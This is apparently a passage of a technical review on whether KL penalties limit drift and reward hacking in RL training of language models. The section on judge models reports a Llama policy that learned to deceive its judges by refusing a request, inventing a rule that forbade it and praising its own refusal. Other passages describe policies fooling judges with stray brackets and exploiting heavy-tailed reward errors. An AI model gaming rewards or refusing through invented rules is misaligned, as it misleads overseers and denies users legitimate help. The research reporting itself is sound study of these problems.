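Han and colleagues did make that comparison, training Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps. The three rewards were an answer matcher alone, the matcher plus a bonus for short responses, and the matcher plus their self-aligned reward, which is higher when the policy assigns the response a much higher probability with the question than without it. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems, with average response length in tokens in brackets.

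| Reward | β = 0.001 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | 53.37% (763) | 53.97% (779) |
| Answer matcher and length bonus | 52.64% (572) | 52.82% (634) |
| Answer matcher and self-aligned reward | 54.13% (602) | 53.31% (560) |

Removing the penalty helped slightly when the matcher was the only reward, and hurt slightly when the reward included the policy's own estimates. Han and colleagues suggest that the self-aligned part of the reward came to dominate in the second case, making responses shorter and less accurate. We would expect this pattern if fallible feedback needs a tighter limit, but the effects are small. The size of the test sets alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points, and variation between training runs adds to that. The comparison is also only between no penalty and a very light one, so it provides little evidence about β = 0.05 or above.

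A penalty was more useful when the policy learned from out-of-date responses. Large training systems often run asynchronously, with some machines writing responses from an older copy of the policy while others update it. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using responses that lagged by up to 5, 10 or 20 updates. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable at β = 0.005, as long as they applied the penalty in one of two suitable ways. An automatic check graded the puzzles in every run, so the instability came from the training system, not unreliable feedback.

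Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a different trade-off on tasks whose answers cannot be checked. They rewarded a policy for the log-probability it gave to a stored proof after writing out its reasoning. Without a penalty, one model's average reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and the model did no better than one trained only to imitate the proofs. Raising β preserved more of the reference model's longer reasoning but made the stored proofs less probable, which lowered the proxy reward. The result does not bear directly on tasks with a verifier, for which they reported no run without a penalty.

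### How far policies move without a penalty

Setting β to zero leaves other limits on drift in place. *DAPO* still clips the probability ratio, with an upper limit of 1.28 instead of the usual 1.2, and uses a small learning rate. Most of the comparisons above also lasted only a few hundred steps, so the policies had little time to drift.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba measured how far training moved models from their starting points. At each position in responses written by the trained models, the team compared the next-token probabilities of the trained model with those of the model it started from. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the Qwen2.5-32B model trained with *DAPO*'s method, and at over 98% for a model trained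 from the same start by SimpleRL, a more restrictive method based on GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed many more positions.

These figures suggest that a model can learn to reason without rewriting its whole distribution, but the total drift can still be large. If 17% of the positions in a 10,000-token response each contributed 0.05 nats of KL, the sum would be 85 nats. The changed positions also have a large effect on accuracy. When the Qwen team had the original model write a response but substituted the trained model's choices for a small fraction of the tokens, accuracy rose progressively toward the trained model's level. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's choices with the original's lowered accuracy to the original model's level.

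The two 32-billion-parameter models differed in more than the penalty, so the gap between 83% and 98% does not measure the penalty's effect. In a closer comparison, the team trained a smaller model twice on the same data, with an upper clipping limit of 1.2 in one run and 1.28 in the other. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged but made the largest changes bigger. Clipping therefore affects where a policy moves as well as how much, so two runs with β = 0 can drift quite differently.

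### Long runs with a moving reference

The NVIDIA team trained for much longer, about 16,000 GPU-hours, and kept a penalty throughout. *Scaling Up RL* accepts that the case against the penalty often holds for a base model, which has not yet had supervised fine-tuning. But the team started from a model that had already learned to write coherent chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output, so they had more reason to keep the trained model close to it.

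The team's main concern was entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's next-token choices are. A policy trained with GRPO learns little once its responses to the same problem are nearly identical. Without a penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. Adding a penalty with β set to 0.0001 slowed the fall, as did *DAPO*'s higher clipping limit, and the team used both.

Over a long run, however, the KL penalty began to block progress. It increasingly dominated the objective as the policy drifted, and the updates shrank. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer, clearing its running averages of past updates. After one reset, scores on programming problems recovered from a sharp fall. Over eight successive runs, average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code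 and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model had often ignored.

This result is weaker support for a fixed limit than it may seem. Like DeepSeek-AI's updates to its reference model, the resets meant that the penalty limited how fast the model drifted rather than how far it drifted in total. The resets also restarted the optimizer, and some coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of responses per problem. *Scaling Up RL* reports no run of the same length with β = 0, so it is unknown how much the penalty contributed to the success.

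### The penalty that GRPO actually applies

A training run with a reported β may not be applying the penalty in the written objective. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy, so adjusting the policy changes both the log-ratio for each response and how often each response appears. GRPO estimates the divergence from sampled responses, puts the estimate in the training objective and differentiates it automatically. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient captures only the change in the log-ratios.

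If the estimate is the plain log-ratio, the first effect averages out to zero, and the supposed penalty adds noise without any restraint. GRPO uses a less noisy estimate,

ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π),

which has the same average as the log-ratio. When software differentiates it, all of the restraint comes from the ρ/π term, and that term pushes toward a different goal. It reduces KL(ρ, π), the divergence with the two models swapped. The swapped divergence is large when the policy abandons responses that the reference model favours. It charges very little for taking up a response that the reference model would almost never write.

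This matters for reward hacking. Tang and Munos give the optimum under the swapped penalty as

π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take again the response that has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken score 2 points above all the others. At β = 0.2, the intended penalty holds it to 2%, but under the swapped penalty it reaches 90%. Even at β = 1 it reaches 50%, against less than 0.001% under the intended one. GRPO applies its formula to one token at a time and ignores the effect of early tokens on later drift, so these figures are only a guide to what happens in long responses.

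The error makes little difference while the policy is close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH at β = 0.001, and the correct penalty and GRPO's version gave similar rewards for the same amount of drift. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence between the two, which started far apart. The correct version reduced the divergence steadily, but GRPO's version made little progress. They suspect that long reasoning runs may also reveal a difference, but they did not test this.

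One way to correct the gradient is to subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward without differentiating that term. Shah and colleagues compared this with GRPO's version over 250 steps of training on MATH. With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the corrected penalty gave relative score gains of 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on the college science tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 15.94% and 3.65%. Scores still fell as β rose under both versions, so the correction reduced the harm from a given penalty but didn't justify a heavier one.

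Shah and colleagues also found that entropy stayed higher under GRPO's version than under the corrected one. This is consistent with a penalty that mainly discourages the policy from abandoning the reference model's usual responses. It may also help explain the NVIDIA result, because that team used GRPO's estimate. If so, their success with a small penalty is evidence that preserving variety helps long training, but much weaker evidence that the penalty protects a policy from errors in its feedback.

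## The case that a KL penalty is the wrong safeguard

Other researchers think the choice of β matters less than both of these camps believe. KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, not whether it has improved. In the earlier three-response example, the move toward response C produces a KL divergence of 0.58 nats whether C is the best answer or nonsense that the reward model scores too highly. On this view, no setting of β can make up for bad feedback, so developers should fix the reward or steer training away from responses whose reward is probably wrong.

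### What a limit on drift can guarantee

A KL penalty does give some protection against wrong responses that pass a check, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out how much in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If exact gradient ascent starts from a reference model with pass rate p, the policy's KL divergence can never exceed (1 − p)/β, because the average reward can rise by at most 1 − p. The probability of accepted errors can then change by at most √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality.

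These bounds are useful only when the KL limit is very tight. To guarantee that accepted errors rise by no more than 10 percentage points, a developer has to keep KL within 0.02 nats, which requires β = 25 if the starting pass rate is 50%. At β = 0.001, the first bound allows KL to reach 500 nats, but the second guarantees nothing once KL exceeds 2 nats.

A tight limit also preserves the reference model's mistakes. At the optimum, equally rewarded responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If the reference model writes four correct responses for every wrong one that the verifier accepts, a fifth of the rewarded responses stay wrong, whatever the value of β. If training improves that ratio, the penalty pulls it back. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer of about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication, with a verifier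 that accepted certain wrong answers. Raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty tied the policy to the reference model's mix of accepted answers.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a bad proxy without fixing the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that KL control works well only if the reference policy or the proxy is already good. If both are poor, a tight limit keeps the policy close to poor behaviour, and a loose one lets it exploit the proxy.

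### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a severe version of it for RLHF. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines what a policy can do with very little drift when the errors are sometimes enormous.

Whether a KL penalty works as a safeguard depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how fast the probability of an error above x falls as x grows. A tail is *heavy* if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light* otherwise. Formally, a tail is heavy if e^(ax) · P(error > x) goes to infinity for every a > 0. If P(error > x) is 1/x², errors above 100 occur once in 10,000 responses. If it is e^(−x), they occur about once in 3 × 10⁴³ responses.

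A policy can exploit a heavy tail in the reward by raising the probabilities of all responses that score above some very high threshold by a common factor and lowering all the others slightly. Suppose the reference model reaches a reward of 10,000 with probability 10⁻⁸, and the new policy does so with probability 10⁻³. The average reward rises by 10,000 × 10⁻³, or about 10 points. The rare responses add 10⁻³ × ln(10⁵) = 0.0115 nats to the KL divergence and the others subtract 0.0010, so the total is about 0.01 nats.

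With a higher threshold, the same gain takes even less drift. In each row of the table below, the policy raises the average reward by about 10 points. The last two columns give the drift this takes when the reference model reaches the threshold t with probability 1/t² (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light tail).

| Threshold t | New probability of reaching it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
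|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, higher scores become rare so quickly that aiming for them does not reduce the required drift. With the heavy tail, aiming for higher scores shrinks the required drift toward zero, so the penalized objective has no maximum, however large β is. At β = 0.1, the policy in the third row gains 10 points and its penalty is 0.001. At β = 1,000, the penalty would cancel that gain, but the penalty for the policy in the fourth row would be only 0.15.

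Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward has a light tail, its average under the trained model must approach its average under the reference model as KL approaches zero. Mroueh's bound, for example, implies that a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most 0.14 standard deviations if the true reward's tail is no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The last step is to show that a language model could behave this way. A model builds its response one token at a time, each token has a predictable effect on the text, and the reward depends only on the finished response. For any distribution over responses, there is therefore some choice of token probabilities that produces it, and the token-level divergences add up to the divergence over whole responses. Such a policy would match the reference model on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and produce something extreme on the other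 one.

Some other measures of drift do reflect the change. The χ² divergence used by Laidlaw and colleagues is about 100 in every heavy-tailed row of the table. Capping the ratio of the two probabilities, as a quantilizer does, also works, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post on the result. With a cap of ten, the response worth 10,000 points could add only about 0.001 to the average. But the danger also exists without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the true reward of the kept responses falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises.

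### From the theorem to real training

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million sampled responses. In that many draws from the reference model, a response with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would have only about a 5% chance of appearing. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that developers could spot such responses, since any reward large enough to distort training would be an outlier. The reply was that future training methods might optimize more effectively, or less visibly, than current ones.

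Kwa and colleagues themselves expect that under a KL penalty, proxy reward and divergence will more likely grow together, which leaves room for true reward to improve. They worry more about a cap on KL. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks, and how extreme the hacks are. Once average proxy reward is high, the policy can gain more within the cap by giving up quality to make room for more extreme hacks than by hacking less often.

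They also proved that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero. Suppose both are standard normal. The optimal policy then raises each by 1/β, so the true reward rises by 2 points at β = 0.5 and by 10 at β = 0.1. Half of the proxy's gain is true reward. In this case a loose limit is best, even though the reward model's scores have a correlation of only 0.71 with the true reward.

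The result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Only mediocre responses, those within one point of the mean, have any error, and its standard deviation is 2. Among responses with a proxy reward above 5, mediocre ones outnumber truly excellent ones by more than 10,000 to 1. However high the threshold goes, the average true reward never rises by more than about one point.

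To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

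Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by only about 0.02 points. This is the reverse of the catastrophic case, in which a small divergence brings a large gain in score. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed too.

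Kwa and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the KL penalty. The first is that heavy-tailed errors in the reward model would defeat it completely, though they found no heavy tails in the reward models they tested. Reward hacking still happens with models like these, and they suspect the cause is dependence between error and true reward, meaning that responses the model badly overrates may also tend to be bad. Such dependence is probably common, and a penalty may or may not help when it is present.

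The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards, as Kwa and colleagues point out. If no response can score above 1, a response written 0.1% of the time can contribute at most 0.001 to the average. Pass/fail checks are already bounded, and developers can bound a reward model's scores by clipping them. But clipping is a poor fix when the extreme values are real. A stock-trading system with clipped rewards, for example, would be penalized no more for an enormous loss than for one that just reached the limit.

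### A sweep of KL coefficients with a judge model

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary reward hacking that bounded scores did not prevent. The researchers, at Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold" judge that scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies with GRPO on a small judge's scores and used the gold judge to check whether the policies had really improved.

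Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the KL penalty's coefficient, β, set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The training scores came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that did not reason before scoring. Its agreement with the gold judge was 87.8 on a standard scale where 100 is perfect. They found similar reward hacking at every value of β, with the gold judge's scores falling as training went on. This agrees with earlier experiments in which a penalty did little more than stopping early would have done.

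Liu and colleagues write that policies reached high scores from the training judge when β was "larger than 0.01". This is puzzling because a heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller". If so, the heavier penalties slowed the rise in proxy reward without protecting the gold score. If "larger" is correct, even the heaviest penalty was too weak to keep the proxy reward low. The paper reports no KL values, which would have helped to show which reading is correct.

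Changing the judge had a much larger effect than changing β. When a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before scoring, policies trained on its scores kept improving according to the gold judge, even though that judge's agreement with the gold judge was slightly lower, at 85.9. But inspection showed that this better feedback had not stopped the Llama policy from learning to deceive both judges. The policy refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and then praised its own refusal. It also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge.

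### Gradient regularization

If distance from the reference model is the wrong thing to penalize, something else may be a better sign that the reward has gone wrong. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues propose the steepness of the reward. They replace the KL term with a penalty on the size of the gradient, so that training maximizes

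average proxy reward − γ · ‖gradient of average proxy reward‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model does not appear, so the policy can drift any distance as long as it settles where the reward is flat.

The argument for flatness has three steps. A small gradient favours parameter settings where small changes to the parameters barely affect the average reward. Under suitable assumptions, small changes to a response then barely affect its proxy reward either. If the true reward also changes gradually between similar responses, a sharp jump in the proxy must be a mistake, such as when a reward model scores a wrong answer far higher once it has extra brackets.

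Ackermann and colleagues express the last step as a bound on the reward model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts which of two responses is better. Let P be the probability that two responses drawn from the policy are within distance d of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than g. Let L be the most that true reward can change per unit of distance. Then, when g is greater than Ld,

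excess loss ≥ 2 · [s(g) − s(Ld)]² · P,

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With g = 2, Ld = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.013 nats, a small amount next to the 0.69 nats lost by pure guessing. The bound also works in one direction only. Sharp jumps imply errors, but their absence does not imply that the reward is right.

The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, normally distributed around an average with a fixed spread. Text has no such space, and the natural way to measure the distance between two responses would be by how similar their meanings are. The proof also assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, which is a particularly strong assumption in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on experiments to show that the method works for language models.

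The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. In one mathematics experiment, this correction raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

### Why resetting the reference model might help

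This theory also gives a new explanation of reference resets, which the NVIDIA team used to stop the KL term from dominating the objective. If resets did nothing more than that, a smaller β should have the same effect. Each stage of training multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so k completed stages multiply them by exp(kr/β). A single run with coefficient β/k has the same optimum.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They compared two 1-billion-parameter policies, one trained at a fixed β of 0.06 and the other at a β of 0.3 with resets every 200 steps. By step 1,200 the two had similar proxy rewards, but the policy with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. No fixed β matched the resets, and neither did a schedule that divided β by the current stage number.

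Their explanation is that training keeps moving the policy into flatter regions after the proxy reward has levelled off. Within each stage, the gradient grew at first and the reward rose quickly. Later, both the gradient and the reward model's errors on the policy's current responses shrank, so the next stage started where the reward was more accurate. Resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter policy, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Resets made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, which already won 82.5% of comparisons.

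### Results against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues compared gradient regularization with a KL penalty on three kinds of feedback. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward models and also judged the final win rates. The mathematics runs used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with feedback from either an answer matcher or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. The table gives win rates for the reward-model runs and true accuracy for the mathematics runs, in percent.

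| Feedback | Policy size (billions) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3 | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Answer matcher | 0.5 | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer matcher | 1.5 | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
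| Judge | 1.5 | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Gradient regularization came first in every row, but the KL column is at least as useful for choosing β. The KL penalty helped in all five rows with a reward model or a judge and lowered accuracy in both rows with an answer matcher, as we would expect if fallible feedback calls for a tighter limit. In the last row, a policy trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%, compared with 55.5% for the policy trained with the KL penalty.

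The answer-matcher runs rewarded formatting as well as correctness, with up to 3 points for formatting and only 2 for correctness. Without regularization, the smaller policy concentrated on formatting. Ackermann and colleagues saw a subtler failure on the harder MATH problems, where the accuracy of a policy trained without any penalty fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth of the questions after step 250. With gradient regularization, it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Overall accuracy on MATH was 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without it, but they did not test a KL penalty on this set.

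The comparison with KL is fairer in some experiments than in others. For the reward-model runs, the researchers searched over values of β and γ. For GSM8K, they took both values from the earlier experiments without tuning, and used β = 0.05, which is 50 times DeepSeek-AI's setting for R1. That choice may explain some of the accuracy lost with an answer matcher. The 1.5-billion-parameter GSM8K results also appear to come from single runs. When the team repeated the whole reward-model procedure three times at that size, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Reference resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

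### Replies from defenders of the penalty

A defender of KL can answer that the sweep by Liu and colleagues tested only light penalties. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so at β = 0.1, the heaviest penalty in the sweep, each nat of drift subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation. Suppose the reference model writes a response with a top score once in 10,000 attempts. A model that writes only such responses has drifted 9.2 nats, for a penalty of 0.92 standard deviations, but if the scores are roughly normal, its reward rises by more than three. The penalty would not have discouraged this drift. A β of 1 might have, though perhaps the model would then have learned very little.

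Liu and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues both put the KL penalty in the loss, where the gradient error that Tang and Munos identified may have weakened it. Neither team tried the corrected version. The penalty's failures in their experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the way developers commonly apply it than against the objective it is meant to represent.

Gradient regularization ignores whether a response is correct, which is similar to the weakness its supporters see in KL. Moya and colleagues give the simplest example, a verifier that accepts every response. The average reward is then always 1 and the gradient is always zero, so the method does nothing however many responses are wrong. They also prove, more generally, that no method using only the verifier's feedback can guarantee to remove accepted errors without also losing correct responses. Ackermann and colleagues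 accept that their method could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has broad, flat regions of wrong answers, though they did not see this happen. A judge that reliably rewards confident refusals, whatever their wording, might be such a proxy.

The two penalties could also work together. Reference resets already combine them in a sense, since each stage keeps a KL penalty while training settles into a flatter region. Ackermann and colleagues think the KL penalty helps by keeping the policy near the good region that the previous stage found. They tested explicit gradient regularization only as a replacement for KL, so it is unknown whether adding a light KL penalty would have improved the results further.

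## The case for a limit even when the feedback is perfect

Drift can do harm even when every reward is correct. A perfect check on mathematics doesn't reward clear prose or refusing a dangerous request, so training can damage those abilities without lowering the reward. The check also rewards a repeated solution as much as a new one. Researchers who stress these harms would loosen the limit as feedback improves but never remove it.

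### Forgetting and drift

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities while a model learns something new. A model uses the same parameters for every subject, so an update that improves its algebra can also change its answers to medical questions.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether KL divergence predicts this loss. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Some copies learned by imitating example answers, and others by reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. The researchers tried dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Both methods raised accuracy on the new task, but imitation lowered the benchmark scores, while reinforcement learning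 left them nearly unchanged.

The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted how much the model forgot. Among the language models, a curve based on KL alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The 96% that Lambert quotes comes from a much smaller experiment, in which an image classifier learned digits and clothing, then trained further on digits alone. In the digit task, any digit with the same parity as the one pictured was correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labeled with any even digit.

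In the digit task, a model can drift for no benefit. If the starting network spreads its probability evenly over the five even digits, it is already right. Moving all that probability to 0 adds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, of divergence without improving accuracy. Networks trained to imitate such arbitrary labels forgot more about clothing than networks trained by reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead chose correct labels that kept the divergence as low as possible, imitation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

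The best predictor was *forward KL*, KL(ρ, π). The usual penalty swaps the two models and uses *reverse KL*, KL(π, ρ), which explained 93% of the variation in the digit experiment. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under idealized conditions, training on a pass/fail reward leads to whichever perfect policy has the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to limit drift by itself, and the language models trained this way forgot little even with no penalty (β = 0). Both results weaken the argument for a penalty.

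### Whether a penalty prevents forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared training with a penalty for drifting from the reference model (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, with automatic checks as feedback. They measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, on competition mathematics and on two safety tests. The penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

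There was usually little forgetting to prevent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 60.4 points on the puzzles under GRPO, and its other scores rose by 0.5 points on average. A copy trained by imitation gained 25.5 points on the puzzles and lost 36.4 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also found that greater divergence from the starting model did not always come with more forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports no large drop in performance after removing the KL term.

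Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that such tests were too easy, because the models had probably been trained on similar material before. They trained models that read images and text on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

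| Method | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

At this size, the penalty cut the average loss from 10.9 points to 6.5. But across three model sizes, it consistently slowed learning and did not consistently raise final accuracy.

Luo and colleagues think the penalty fails because it applies to the wrong prompts. GRPO measures drift on the current task, but forgetting comes from drift on earlier ones. They proved that accuracy on an earlier task can fall by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the forward divergence per response on that task's prompts. Moya and colleagues used the same formula for accepted errors, but with a different KL. Drift on the current task is a good substitute for drift on an earlier one only if the two tasks have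 similar prompts, which may explain why it predicted forgetting in some experiments and not in others.

CPO needs no data from earlier tasks. After each task, it marks the parameters that changed most and penalizes further changes to them. Marking the same number of parameters at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of parameters mattered.

### Safety and admitting ignorance

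*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores both fell as fine-tuned models drifted further from their starting points, though larger models lost less. Training on tasks with checkable answers may do less damage. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after training on mathematics or code with a verifier. The rate of harmful answers to dangerous prompts fell by about 3 points on average, but it rose by about 25 points in models trained by imitation.

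That average includes a mathematics model with weak safeguards, whose rate on the largest test fell from 62.6% to 38.0% in one run. On the same test, the rate for a 32-billion-parameter chat model rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. So training with a verifier does not reliably preserve safety behaviour, even if it does less damage than imitation.

Cho and colleagues proved that the optimal policy keeps the reference model's safety rate if the safety of a response is independent of its success. If it isn't, the rate can change by up to √χ². If the reference model succeeds half the time and training removes only its failures, χ² is 1 and the bound allows any change. The experiments did not vary the penalty weight β, so they cannot show whether the penalty helped.

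Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a clearer loss. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition problems with known answers and gave no reward for replying "I don't know". After training, the models declined to answer at most 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, and in some cases the refusal rate had fallen by more than 80%. This would have happened even if the check had been flawless on every training problem, because refusing was never the correct response.

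### Losing variety

A model can also become more accurate while solving fewer kinds of problem. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in half its attempts and another in a tenth. Its average accuracy is 30% and its expected pass@16 is 91%. If training makes it always solve the first and never the second, its accuracy rises to 50% but its expected pass@16 falls to 50%. This loss matters to anyone who plans to sample many answers and check them, and to later training, which cannot reinforce a solution that the model no longer produces.

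In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues observed this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries. The table gives results on held-out queries from the training benchmark, on a second query benchmark and on six sets of mathematics problems. The mathematics column averages pass@k, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | One answer | Pass@16 | Pass@16, second benchmark | Mathematics |
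|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| *DAPO*'s method, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

The usual penalty preserved some variety on the training benchmark but gave the worst result on mathematics. Training does not always reduce variety, however. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with GRPO, its average pass@k on mathematics rose from 65.4% to 67.7%, although it solved two fewer problems out of 30 on each of the two hardest sets.

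### Penalizing a different divergence

Suppose the reference model writes two correct solutions with equal probability. If the policy shifts to 99% and 1%, reverse KL is 0.64 nats and forward KL is 1.61. If the second solution falls to 0.01%, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, but forward KL reaches 3.91. Reverse KL can never exceed ln 2 here, so it hardly discourages the policy from dropping the second solution, whereas forward KL grows without limit as that solution's probability approaches zero.

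Li and colleagues apply forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence only to problems that the model has already mastered. The reference model first attempts each problem eight times. For the Llama model, a problem counts as mastered if at least six attempts succeed. Training then penalizes the policy for lowering the probability of stored correct answers to those problems, which works like rehearsal. Because the answers are stored, the reference model does not have to run during training.

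The method therefore changes both the divergence and the problems it applies to, and the table cannot separate their effects. A further run partly separates them by applying the Jensen–Shannon penalty to the whole dataset. Pass@16 reached 76.6% on the training benchmark and 90.3% on the second one, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO without a penalty. Changing the divergence can preserve more variety, but applying a penalty to every problem still slows learning.

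### Other ways to protect what the reward leaves out

Critics of the penalty reply that developers can protect other abilities more directly. In an early example that Lambert describes, OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF updates for its InstructGPT model to repair drops in scores on public language benchmarks. Developers could also average the trained model's parameters with the starting model's, which undoes some of the drift after training instead of resisting it throughout.

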